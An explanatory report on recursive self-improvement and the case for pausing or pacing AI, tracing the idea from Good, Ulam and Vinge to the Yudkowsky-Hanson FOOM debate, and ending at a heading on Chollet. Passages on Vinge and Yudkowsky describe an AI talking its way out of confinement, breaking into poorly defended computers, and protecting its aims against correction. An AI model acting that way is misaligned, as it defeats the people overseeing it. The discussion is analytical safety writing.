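# Recursive self-improvement and the case for pausing AI: history, mechanism and enforcement

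## What is recursive self-improvement?

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help with the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then help with further research. The idea dates from the 1960s, when no machine could take part in research. By 2026, the companies that build frontier models (those at or near the highest capability reached so far) were running an early version of this process, with people still making the main decisions.

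In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark describe how the company uses its Claude models for this work. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the computers and very little explanation. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the debugging flag responsible, then confirmed a fix. Claude also runs experiments. With each new release, Anthropic gives the model a program that trains a small AI system and asks for a faster version that still passes the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In a more open-ended project, a group of Claude agents (models that act on their own over many steps) studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared their findings with one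 another. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, but the agents designed every experiment.

This kind of work contributes to the next Claude, which can then do somewhat more of it. People at Anthropic still make most of the decisions about which problems matter, which results to trust, and when to give up on an approach.

### How a frontier model is made

A new model starts as a collection of ideas, such as a change to the network's design, a better filter for the training data or a new kind of practice task. Researchers test these in experiments, many of them on small models, because trying every idea at full size would cost far too much. The training run that produces the final model comes at the end of this search, according to *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI.

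That run begins with pretraining, in which the network predicts what comes next in an enormous body of text and adjusts its internal numbers, or weights, to predict better. Developers track progress by the loss, a measure of how poorly the model predicts text. Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss at this stage can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining but does not reflect later training.

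A pretrained model can continue a piece of text, and post-training turns it into a useful assistant. The main method of post-training is now reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a person or program scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. Kaplan says this is where models learn to solve science problems, write code, and be helpful and honest. Much of the work on alignment, which means making a system's aims and behaviour match what its developers and users intend, also happens during post-training.

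AI systems can take part in post-training as well as in the research before it. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng et al., 2026) surveys dozens of such methods. In one, STaR, a model writes out its reasoning on many problems, a filter selects some of the attempts, and the model trains on those. In another, Absolute Zero, the model invents reasoning tasks and checks the answers by running code.

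In the last stage, deployment, the company releases the model to customers and uses it internally, sometimes before the public release. Internal use matters more for recursive self-improvement because the company can use the finished model in research on its successor. It could do this without ever releasing the model to the public.

### Compute and algorithmic efficiency

All of these stages use computing power, or compute. Training compute is used for the run that produces a model, and experimental compute for the trials used to decide how to set up that run. Inference compute is used to run finished models, whether for customers or for research inside the company.

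Epoch AI found that final training runs make up a minority of research and development compute spending at OpenAI and at two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the share at OpenAI in 2024 was only about 10%. An AI researcher with plenty of ideas would therefore still need many chips to find out which of them work. Popular accounts tend to mention only training and inference, and so leave out a large part of compute spending.

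A model's capability depends on both training compute and algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little compute it takes to reach a given level of capability. According to Cunningham and colleagues, matching the pretraining loss of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI built in 2019, took about one seven-hundredth as much compute in 2026 as it did in 2019, so the compute required fell by a factor of roughly 2.5 each year. In the simplest models of AI progress, efficiency and training compute multiply, so doubling either one has the same effect. A company that cannot buy more chips can still train a better model if its researchers, human or AI, find better algorithms.

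The multiplication is a simplification, because some algorithms help little or not at all in small training runs but a great deal in large ones. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson (2026) illustrates this with invented numbers for "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of the network for each piece of text. It might save a factor of 1.1 in a small run and a factor of 4 in one 100,000 times larger. Gains like that are hard to spot in small experiments and hard to exploit without more training compute.

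### Competing definitions

People who agree on all of this still define recursive self-improvement differently. The broadest definition includes any technology that contributes to its own improvement. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this would cover almost every technology in human history. Toolmakers have long used machine tools to make better machine tools, and engineers design new computer chips on computers.

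In June 2026, Anthropic used a much narrower definition, reserving the term for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously. "We are not there yet," Favaro and Clark wrote. Three months later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used the same term in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI, and wrote that this was starting to happen across the industry. AI did advance over that summer, but the two statements seem to contradict each other mostly because the definition changed.

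Other writers focus less on who does the work and count only loops that make progress accelerate. Liu and colleagues call improvement recursive when it extends to the mechanism that produces improvements. A model that trains on its own filtered reasoning may get better at mathematics with every round, but if the procedure for generating, filtering and training stays as humans wrote it, the system has not become better at improving itself. This distinction is useful for checking claims about self-improving systems, many of which turn out to describe a fixed procedure that someone has run several times.

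Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, seems to give the most practical account, which treats self-improvement as a spectrum. Eli Lifland (2026) quotes the passage in full in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. At one end, AI companies have for years used models to speed up the mathematical operations on their chips and to write code that filters data, uses Amodei calls mundane. At the other end, a model builds its successor, which builds its own successor, with no human intervening in the process or even understanding it. Amodei calls this "full RSI", thinks it may be possible in the near future, and considers it dangerous for any company to attempt. If self-improvement is a spectrum, it makes little sense to ask whether it has begun, and the harder problem is deciding where to draw a line.

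### From feedback loop to intelligence explosion

Cunningham and colleagues use four terms to distinguish the share of the work that AI does from how fast progress goes as a result. Each term describes something that can happen without the next.

A *feedback loop* exists whenever a system's outputs later become its inputs. Anthropic had one between 2023 and 2025, when its staff asked chatbots for short pieces of code and pasted the results into their own files. This code helped the staff build better chatbots, but the chatbots could not have done the research themselves.

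Research becomes *automatable* when AI can make technological improvements at least as good as those of human researchers, at the same cost and without help. Companies might still employ people to do the research, because they are slow to adopt the new systems or because a regulator forbids them from automating it. Several proposals for slowing AI down would keep models from doing research that they are capable of doing.

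Automating research also does not guarantee that it speeds up. In a made-up example, AI systems do all the research at a company, and each doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes twice as much work as the one before because the easy ideas go first. If each doubling also makes the AI researchers one and a half times as productive, and the first takes 12 months, the second will take 16 and the third about 21, so progress slows down even though the research is fully automated. If each doubling instead makes the AI researchers three times as productive, the second takes 8 months and the third a little over 5, with no added staff or chips. This is *self-sustaining acceleration*, meaning progress that speeds up even when outside inputs stop growing.

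If the second pattern continued forever, an infinite number of doublings would fit into three years. Cunningham and colleagues use *intelligence explosion* in this strict mathematical sense, to mean that capabilities reach infinity in finite time. In its looser, more common sense, the phrase means an AI-driven acceleration that packs years of progress into months or less. Only the looser sense matters for policy, since some resource would always run out before capabilities became infinite.

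The acceleration from recursive self-improvement might end early. Some algorithms are already close to their maximum efficiency. If the low-level code that runs on the chips achieves 50% of the possible efficiency, for example, researchers can at most double it. Or suppose that training depends on two processes of equal cost, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI made that process free, the total cost would fall only by half. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates for a time and then stalls until AI can work on whatever is limiting it. An acceleration could also stay narrow, with rapid gains in tasks whose results a computer can check, such as optimising code, and much slower gains in the messier work that makes up most of the economy.

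In 1965, I. J. Good argued that machines able to design better machines would lead to an intelligence explosion, but he did not spell out the steps in between. Most of the current disagreement is about those steps.

### Pausing, pacing and banning

A pause is a temporary halt to developing more capable frontier models. Pacing slows the growth in capability so that safety work can keep up. As Amodei describes pacing, companies would take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. He is explicit that this does not mean an end to model training or technical progress. In November he called stopping or pausing "infeasible and undesirable".

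In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) compares the situation to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog, somewhere near the Grand Canyon. A pause means stopping the car. Häggström first understood pacing to mean slowing to 50 km/h, but revised this to 85 after reading the details of Anthropic's offer. The comparison is unkind, but it shows that pacing is a matter of degree and may range from almost no change to nearly a halt.

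This report refers repeatedly to two tools for pacing AI development. A waiting period is a set time after a company builds a new model during which it may not use that model to improve later ones. A research compute cap limits the computing power a company may spend on AI research and development. *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) discusses which activities should count toward such a cap. The simplest rule would count everything an AI company does. Westover and Sheffield prefer a narrower one that leaves companies free to spend compute on safety research and on giving outsiders access to models, and they would rather count some harmless work by mistake than miss work that speeds up progress. A pause also needs a rule for which activities it covers. If a company postponed its next pretraining run while its agents carried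 on with experiments, it would delay one stage of recursive self-improvement, but the process would continue.

Unlike a permanent ban, a pause has a condition for ending, though the two can be hard to tell apart in practice. Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. The aim is to prevent dangerous systems until developers know with high confidence how to build them safely. That could take many years, but it would still be a pause because it has a stated condition for ending. Anthropic likewise holds that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who decides.

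Speed is central to both the case for a pause and the main difficulty with one. If AI systems come to do most AI research, the pace may depend on compute rather than the number of researchers. Years' worth of progress could then happen before anyone has learned to control the systems producing it, which strengthens the case for a pause. But the same speed would make a pause harder to enforce, because a company or government that secretly continued for a few months could gain a lead that the others might never close.

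## Where did the idea come from?

The idea of recursive self-improvement dates from the middle of the twentieth century, and the phrase came later. Writers on AI usually credit a 1965 paper by the British statistician I. J. Good, although he had already described the process in a lecture in December 1958. He called the result an "explosion". A few earlier remarks come close, but none of them involves a machine designing a better machine.

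### Learning, programming and accelerating technology

In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, questioned the common belief that nobody can make a machine think for them. The paper was a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme produced in Manchester. Turing proposed starting with a fairly simple machine and educating it. A schoolmaster who did not know its workings in detail would teach it through a typewriter keyboard with two extra keys, one for pleasure and one for pain. The machine would record its experiences and, when it had to make a choice, look up what had happened in similar cases.

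If the precedents conflicted, the machine would at first apply some crude rule, such as counting votes. Turing thought that a well-educated machine would eventually investigate this rule and might arrive at a much more sophisticated one. This is the closest he comes in the talk to describing self-improvement, since the machine would be changing how it chooses as well as what it chooses. But he expected the crude rules to work reasonably well, and his conclusions do not depend on the machine improving them.

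Those conclusions were about losing control of machines, a worry that is older than the idea of recursive self-improvement. Turing said that once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". The machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He said people should expect them to take control at some stage, as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*.

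Good had worked with Turing as a code-breaker during the war. Reviewing a book on calculating machines by the physicist D. R. Hartree, Good (1951) wrote that a machine would probably go from being our intellectual inferior to our superior "if the machine could do its own programming". He must have meant something quite demanding, because The Spectator (1951) reported in August that large computers could already modify their own programmes. Good spent one sentence on the threshold and remarked that such speculation would not have suited the book's matter-of-fact style.

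He later cited the review as a source for the intelligence explosion, but it describes only a threshold, with no loop of self-improvement. The threshold has not held up well either. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, report that AI systems now write most of the code at the companies that build them, but people there still direct the research.

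The word "singularity" has a separate origin. *John von Neumann*, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam's (1958) tribute to his late friend, describes a conversation about the "ever accelerating progress of technology". In Ulam's paraphrase, this progress seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not continue as we know it. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving normally, as 1/x does at zero.

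This remark is about technology in general, and the acceleration it describes could come entirely from human inventors. Recursive self-improvement is the more specific claim that progress accelerates because research produces better researchers. Von Neumann was working on a theory of automata towards the end of his life, so he might well have made the connection, but Ulam does not report that he did. In *Can we survive technology*, published in Fortune in 1955, von Neumann worried that technological progress had outgrown a world too small and too poorly organised to hold it.

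### Good's intelligence explosion

*Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), the printed version of a lecture Good gave at IBM, is mostly about the perceptron, an early artificial neural network. The idea of recursive self-improvement appears on the last page. Good wrote that once people have a good enough machine, perhaps at a cost of $100 million, "it can be put to work designing an even better machine". An explosion would then "clearly occur", and people would hand all the problems of science and technology over to machines. Good thought this might lead to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem. He wrote that the important thing would be to give them the aim of serving human beings.

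The lecture also defines a kind of learning that fits the modern idea rather well. In Good's sense, a system learns if it uses experience to improve its procedure for reaching some aim. In "learning of type II", it improves the procedure it uses to make those improvements. Liu and colleagues make much the same distinction in their definition of "recursive". Good did not connect type II learning with the explosion, although a machine that designs better designers is an example of it.

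Good was already concerned about the speed of the change. He suspected that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it neared a "critical size", so the world would pass very quickly from having no very good machines to having a great many excellent ones. He therefore valued attempts to simulate intelligence on ordinary computers, which would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt. The wish for more time is thus as old as the idea of recursive self-improvement, though Good hoped to gain that time by starting the work early rather than by holding later work back, as a pause would.

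*The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962), a short essay for a collection of scientific speculations, described how the first such machine might be built. Researchers would first build a machine that was potentially as intelligent as a small lizard, and then spend many times more on one that matched a human baby. For a small percentage more, they could build one that matched the baby Newton. They would educate this machine, teach it how it was made and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good guessed that this would happen in 1978.

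The famous version came three years later in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which opens, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Most of its fifty-odd pages present a theory of how brains store memories and meanings. The psychologist Donald Hebb had proposed that groups of neurons, which he called cell assemblies, underlie thought. Good added smaller groups, or subassemblies, which different assemblies can share and which may stay active after an assembly has stopped firing. On this theory, the meaning of a statement lies largely in the subassemblies it leaves active. Good wanted such a theory because he thought that designing an ultraintelligent machine would require a better understanding of the brain, thought, or both.

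I. J. Good imagined the ultraintelligent machine as a very large artificial neural network that would be very good at ordinary language and that people would train partly by positive and negative reinforcement. That is a fair outline of a frontier model in 2026. He also suggested that tiny radio transmitters might connect the artificial neurons. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build the machine before the end of the twentieth century.

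Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Recursive self-improvement does not require a machine this capable, because one that was excellent at designing machines and poor at everything else could still improve its successors.

Since the machine would be very expensive, Good tried to estimate what it would be worth. An economist had put the value of John Maynard Keynes to the world at £100 billion or more. Good suggested that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a "megakeynes", a million times as much, because it would give the human race a good chance of surviving indefinitely. He added that "the sign is uncertain", since the machine might instead make the human race redundant. He doubted that anyone would spend more than a "millikeynes", about £100 million, before seeing the machine work.

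In the paper's best-known sentence, Good calls the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This proviso limits only the claim about the last invention, and the intelligence explosion could happen whether or not the machine was docile. The proviso is also somewhat circular, because people would learn how to control the machine by asking it, but they could trust its answer only if it was already cooperative.

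Good does not explain how to make a machine docile, a gap that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky later made central to his warnings. Good repeats the "last invention" claim in his conclusions without the proviso about docility. He may have omitted it only for brevity, since he had complained earlier in the paper that people seldom raised the point outside science fiction.

### Does the argument work?

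The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, credits Good's 1965 paper with the basic argument for an intelligence explosion. Good gave it in two sentences. With the unstated step filled in, it runs as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design a machine better than itself.
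4. That machine could design a better one still, and so on.
5. So there would be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

The first premise is true by definition, though it doesn't show that anyone can build such a machine. The second is hard to deny. Together they imply that the machine could design better machines than any person could. The third claim, that it could design a machine better than itself, follows only if we also assume that the first ultraintelligent machine was about the best that people could design and that something better is possible.

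The comparison with "any man" raises a further difficulty. Building the first such machine would probably take a large number of people many years. A machine that outdid each of them separately might still take a long time to outdo them all together. Running many copies would help, and so would their speed, since Good expected electronic components to work about a million times as fast as neurons. So this is probably more a flaw in the proof than a reason to reject its third step.

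The larger problem is the move from the fourth step to the fifth. "Better" doesn't specify how much better, or how soon. Suppose the first machine scores 100 on some scale of ability, its successor 150, the next 175 and the next 187.5. If the gains keep halving, every machine designs a better one but none reaches 200.

Even without such a ceiling, progress could slow down, just as fully automated research can. In all three cases below, each new machine is better than the last by the same percentage, and the first redesign takes a year. The numbers are invented, and all three cases satisfy the first four steps of the argument.

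| Each machine's speed at design work, compared with the last | Work in each redesign, compared with the last | Years taken by successive redesigns | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 3 times | 1, 2, 4, 8 | Progress slows |
| 2 times | 2 times | 1, 1, 1, 1 | Progress stays steady |
| 4 times | 2 times | 1, ½, ¼, ⅛ | Progress accelerates |

If each redesign makes the machines *k* times as fast and the work grows by a factor of *m* each time, each redesign takes *m/k* times as long as the one before. The process therefore accelerates only if *k* is greater than *m*. In that case, if the first redesign takes *T* years, the endless series would take *T* × *k*/(*k* − *m*) years in total, which is two years in the last row. In the first row, the fifth machine would arrive after 15 years and the sixth after 31.

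Good's argument therefore also needed each improvement to speed up design by more than it raised the difficulty of the next one. Chan and colleagues' modern version for AI software requires the returns to research effort, *r*, to be above 1.

Part of Good's conclusion still holds without this premise. His machine "far surpasses" people by definition, so it exceeds human intelligence before it designs anything. Progress might also be extremely fast without accelerating, if the machines did a year's worth of human research every day. In a 1962 note, Good had explained that by "explosive" he meant far faster than any science had ever developed. A single large jump in speed could fit that description. The loop affects whether the pace would keep rising after the jump.

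In his 1962 essay, Good allowed that machine intelligence might have a "ceiling", in which case he thought the main hope for an explosion in science would be specially bred human geniuses. He also wondered whether a brain above a certain size would have insurmountable problems of organisation, as companies and countries can. But he considered it "odds on" that there was no ceiling. The editor of the collection was less confident, and inserted a comment that some scientific problems might hold up even a very capable machine for a very long time.

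Good's closest attempt at defending the missing premise was an argument about cost. In 1965 he thought it fairly probable that if people could build a machine with ordinary human intelligence, they could build an ultraintelligent one for double the price. If so, a modest amount of extra hardware would produce a large gain in intelligence. But this argument concerns only the first ultraintelligent machine, not how hard the later redesigns would be. Even if machines could keep improving without limit, each step could still take longer than the last.

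### Vinge and the singularity

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, combined Good's argument with Ulam's word, "singularity". In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, a page on his website, Vinge lists a magazine piece from January 1983 as his first attempt at the subject in print. He made the argument more fully in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium. There he quotes Good and Ulam and points out that von Neumann seems to have been thinking of normal progress, whereas for Vinge the essence of the singularity was the creation of intelligence greater than human, after which existing ways of predicting the future would stop working. He said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

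Vinge's idea was broader than Good's. Besides a computer that surpassed people, he considered three other routes to the singularity: networks that "wake up", close links between people and computers, and biological improvements to the human brain.

Vinge stated the premise that Good had left out. He wrote that he saw no reason why progress would not include the creation of still more intelligent entities "on a still-shorter time scale". He supported this with an analogy to evolution. Natural selection tests ideas in the world, people can test them in their heads thousands of times faster, and machines would be faster still. The analogy is good evidence that a new kind of mind can bring a large jump in speed, but much weaker evidence that each later generation would arrive sooner than the last.

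Vinge also considered how the singularity might fail to happen. He imagined hardware progress levelling off in the early 2000s because people could not automate the increasingly complex design work it required. The world would have some very powerful computers but no way to improve them further. In this scenario, the difficulty of the work grows faster than the ability to do it. Vinge thought the result would look like a golden age as well as an end of progress.

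Vinge accused Good of not pursuing the most disturbing consequences of the runaway. An ultraintelligent machine, he wrote, would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. This is a little unfair to Good, who had raised the possibility of extermination in 1958, but Vinge went further in asking what anyone could do about it. He thought that a physically confined machine whose mind ran a million times faster than its keepers' would eventually talk its way out. He also thought that rules strict enough to make a machine safe would make it less capable, so competition would favour the more dangerous versions.

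Vinge applied the same reasoning to prohibition. He argued that work would continue even if every government understood the threat and was in "deadly fear" of it, because the economic and military advantages of automation were so great. A law against it "merely assures that someone else will get them first". Good had been more hopeful about international control in 1962. He proposed that there should eventually be only one such machine, under the United Nations, but did not say how the United Nations would find out if someone was secretly building another. He supposed that if America and Russia each built one first, the two machines would decide to merge.

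## How did Yudkowsky turn it into a warning?

Good and Vinge feared that people would lose control of machines that design better machines, but neither said much about how such a machine would improve itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, took up that question in the late 1990s, at first because he wanted to build such a machine. By 2008 he was arguing that the first self-improving machine would by default have the wrong aims, and that its makers might have only weeks or hours to notice.

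### Seed AI and the origin of the phrase

In writings from about 2001, Yudkowsky called the starting point a "seed AI", a program that understands its own design well enough to improve it and can then use the better design to make further improvements. Unlike Good's ultraintelligent machine, it could start out much less capable than people at most things.

Yudkowsky originally meant to build a self-improving AI. The Singularity Institute, which he founded in 2000, was still seeking money to create one in 2006, according to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 review of his predictions. This plan and his later warnings came from the same belief that someone would eventually start an intelligence explosion. He wanted it to be someone who had worked out how to give the machine good aims.

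Cunningham and colleagues say the origin of the phrase "recursive self-improvement" is unclear, but they think Yudkowsky plausibly coined it and credit his work of 2001 and 2008 with popularising it. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* also cites his 2001 work for the term. Parts of the wording are older. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, predicted in 1966 that programs with "a genuine capacity for self-improvement" would set off a rapid evolutionary process. Lectures by von Neumann published the same year describe a critical size above which automata could produce others more complex than themselves, though he meant construction, not research. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, calls self-improving software a dream as old as computer science.

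Yudkowsky used "recursive self-improvement" narrowly, for an AI that rewrites its own way of thinking. It annoyed him when people applied the phrase to the invention of farming. Forethought uses it "very inclusively", even where people still do almost all the work. Yudkowsky's argument depends on the narrow meaning, so it does not automatically apply to the looser kind of self-improvement that AI companies described in 2026.

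### Flat or "FOOM"

Yudkowsky made his fullest case in late 2008, in a debate with Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. They wrote long posts on a blog they shared, which were later collected in a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). In "Recursive Self-Improvement", posted on 1 December 2008, Yudkowsky predicted that AI would at some point "go FOOM". He meant that a single system would improve so much, within weeks or hours, that it could soon deliver technology that would take people decades to develop. The word caught on, and Der Spiegel (2026) explained it to German readers 18 years later.

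Yudkowsky's argument begins with natural selection, which produced the human brain. Selection improves genes, but those improvements rarely make selection itself work better. Sexual reproduction is one of the few exceptions. Selection pressure therefore stayed fairly constant, and brains improved at a steady or slightly rising rate. Getting from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as getting to *Homo erectus* from the species before it. Yudkowsky concluded that the search for better brains had not met steeply diminishing returns, at least up to the human level.

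People then used their brains to produce science and technology. This progress does build on itself, since each discovery helps with others and better farming supports more inventors, and growth has been roughly exponential. But the human brain has barely changed in ten thousand years. Scientists can learn better methods, but they cannot rewire the circuits that produce their ideas.

An AI could improve the system it thinks with. Suppose that its programmers ask it for a better way of storing and retrieving memories. This looks like an ordinary programming task, except that the AI stores its own memories by the old method and can switch to the new one. It then has a better memory for its next task, which may be to improve another part of itself.

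Yudkowsky compared recursive self-improvement to reinvesting the interest on a bond. A bondholder who spends the interest has received $10 after one year, $20 after two and $30 after three. If the bondholder reinvests it, the interest earns interest and the total grows exponentially. The equation changes from *y* = *mt* to *dy/dt* = *my*, whose solution is *y* = *e*ᵐᵗ. Yudkowsky used this example to show why past trends were a poor guide to a future with an extra feedback loop. He didn't think anyone could describe a real AI by solving such an equation.

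Yudkowsky reasoned that if reinvestment turns steady progress into exponential progress, it should turn human progress, which is already exponential, into something much faster. Alternatively, each improvement might yield too little to make the next one possible, and progress would stop. Progress would continue at a pace people found comfortable only if the returns diminished at exactly the right rate, which he thought very unlikely.

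Yudkowsky had good examples of self-improvement loops that stop. An optimising compiler is a program that makes other programs run faster, and a programmer can run it on itself. If the first pass makes it 20% faster, and it uses the time saved to find proportionally more improvements, the second pass brings the total gain to 24% and the third to 24.8%, and further passes never take it beyond 25%. Yudkowsky borrowed the letter *k* from nuclear physics for the amount of further improvement that each improvement sets off. Here *k* is 0.2, and whenever it stays below 1 the total gain is finite.

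Eurisko, a program that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote around 1980, was a more interesting failure. It worked by rules of thumb, some of which could rewrite other rules, including the ones that did the rewriting. For instance, it started with the rule "investigate extreme cases" and came up with a rule to investigate cases close to the extremes. Eurisko designed computer circuits and became champion at the war game Traveller without ever having practised against a person. Yudkowsky stressed that it then ran out of useful changes, even with Lenat helping to prune its rules. Although the program had full access to its own methods, it could not tell where to look for better ones.

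Eurisko therefore supports the prediction that weak systems level off. It can't support the other half of the prediction, that stronger systems shoot up, and no other system had done so either. The claim that there is little in between is also weaker than it looks. If an AI's progress each month equaled the square root of its current ability, an AI that started at 1 would reach 36 after ten months and 121 after twenty. It would keep improving without exploding. Any other power between 0 and 1 would give a similar pattern, so this middle path requires no great coincidence.

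Yudkowsky's better argument was about timescales. An ordinary processor in 2008 could carry out about 10¹⁵ steps in a week and 10¹⁹ in a century. That range is fairly narrow on the scale of computing operations, and there is no particular reason to expect a machine's progress to fall at the slow end, where people could keep up. He added that even a two-year takeoff would be fast enough for his conclusions to hold.

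### Why speed made it a warning

If Yudkowsky was right, the most dangerous stage of AI development would also be the shortest. Hominid brains grew about fivefold over some five million years, but he suggested that an AI might spread onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes, by renting computers or breaking into poorly defended ones. Every later improvement would also run on all of that hardware, so self-improvement that had been slow for years could suddenly accelerate.

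He also expected this system to get so far ahead that no rival could contain it if its aims were wrong. In what he considered the default case, researchers with a shallow understanding of intelligence build an AI that improves itself haphazardly, and some of the changes accidentally alter its aims. Eventually it becomes capable enough to protect its aims from any further change, and people can't correct whatever aims it has by then.

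Yudkowsky called the safe alternative Friendly AI, a system whose makers could guarantee that its aims would survive even a billion revisions in a row. He expected such a system to develop more slowly, because it would have to put off some improvements until it had verified its aims. This resembles pacing, except that the restraint is part of the AI's design and doesn't involve governments or rival companies.

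Hanson asked why developers could not test and monitor an AI as it passed through near-human levels, and slow its development as needed. Many supporters of pacing now propose something similar. Yudkowsky thought tests could not guarantee that an AI had the right aims. Hanson also pointed out that if a takeoff lasted two years and the AI became visible after one, the world would have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that keeping a project secret for two years was difficult but had been done before. So the danger depended on how visible the takeoff was, as well as how fast it was.

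### Hanson's case for shared progress

Hanson accepted that change could be fast. He had predicted that machine intelligence might make the world economy double in between a month and a year. But he objected to the idea that one project could get far ahead of everyone else.

Hanson imagined a business plan for a company called UberTool, which has found tools that are unusually good for improving one another. The company plans to spend millions on improving them in private, using each version to make the next, until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that UberTool had even a tiny chance of success, and why a self-improving AI should be any more plausible.

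The nearest thing to a real UberTool was Douglas Engelbart's laboratory. In 1962 he proposed that his team use computers to build tools that would help them build better tools. He foresaw those tools in detail, and in 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing. But the team did not become radically more productive, even at improving its own tools. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson doubted that a glimpse of modern software would have saved the team. Good tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and the small ones usually come from a big community of makers and users.

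Hanson thought the same was true of minds. In a later post, he imagined someone discovering a deep theory of cities and designing one so superior that its owners take over the world. Nobody worries about this, he argued, because a city works well only when many interdependent details are right. If minds work the same way, they will improve gradually, through contributions from many places, and firms that trade and copy from one another will share the gains.

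Hanson did not find the mathematics persuasive either. He argued that anyone can derive runaway growth by choosing two things that speed each other up and ignoring the rest. In real economies, dozens of factors interact, many of them slowing the others, and the result has usually been ordinary exponential growth. He estimated that Yudkowsky's scenario required about sixty doublings of capability in roughly a week. Yudkowsky thought this overstated his claim. He expected programmers to spend some years improving the AI first, after which it would improve by a factor of a hundred to a million before it could build advanced nanotechnology.

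Yudkowsky's main answer was that Engelbart's tools had not been recursive enough. A mouse makes it easier to edit a document but doesn't help with the hidden mental work of thinking up good ideas. It might make someone 20% more productive overall but only 2% better at inventing the next tool. Engelbart's team also relied on the outside world for nearly all its technology. If a team produces 1% of the progress it uses, a 50% improvement in its own work speeds up that progress by only half a percent. That would change if the tool were itself a mind that could take over the work of all those outside engineers. This is a good reply, but it means one project could pull away only after its AI had taken over most of the work behind its own progress, which is a demanding condition.

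Yudkowsky also doubted that AIs would share much of what they learned. AIs of different designs would store knowledge in different forms, so each would find it easier to learn something itself than to import it. Hanson answered that new technologies nearly always begin in a confusing variety of styles and then converge on a standard, which makes sharing easier. Yudkowsky also argued that even if AIs did share their improvements, nobody could install them in a human brain, so people would become like a country in which no one can invest.

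### Returns on reinvested thinking

By the end of the debate, the two men were mostly arguing about which parts of history to compare AI with. Hanson preferred concepts that economists had already tested on other kinds of growth. Yudkowsky thought those concepts left out the feedback loop in dispute. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) recast the problem as one about returns, meaning how much extra thinking an AI gets back when it invests its thinking in better algorithms or more hardware.

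He illustrated this with the first artificial nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team ran in Chicago in 1942. In a pile of uranium, each neutron leads to an average of *k* new ones. Fermi raised *k* by slowly pulling out a rod that absorbed neutrons. At *k* = 1.0006 the reaction became self-sustaining and doubled every two minutes, and the team shut it down after 28 minutes. It grew this slowly only because a small share of the neutrons came out late. Without the delay, the same *k* would have doubled the reaction every tenth of a second. Fermi could work so close to the threshold because he understood uranium well, but nobody understands equally well how hard it is to improve an AI.

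Yudkowsky described three possible outcomes:

- In a *fizzle*, *k* is below 1. For instance, returns may grow only with the logarithm of the work invested. An AI that puts in 1,000 units of work then gets back about 7, and after reinvesting those it still gets back about 7.
- In a *combustion*, *k* is slightly above 1, as it has been for the world economy. AI gradually raises the growth rate, and no single system contributes more than a small part of the total. He attributed roughly this view to Hanson.
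- In an *explosion*, *k* is well above 1. The first AI with sustainable returns rewrites its software or acquires far more hardware, without waiting for anyone to build new chip factories.

He still thought an explosion more likely, mostly because of the evidence from human evolution, but he presented the size of the returns as an open problem. He wanted each side to write down the curve it assumed so that historical facts could prove it wrong. This improved on "Flat or FOOM", which had been an intuition about equations, because researchers can try to measure a rate of return, as they have since done for AI software.

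### Chollet's objection

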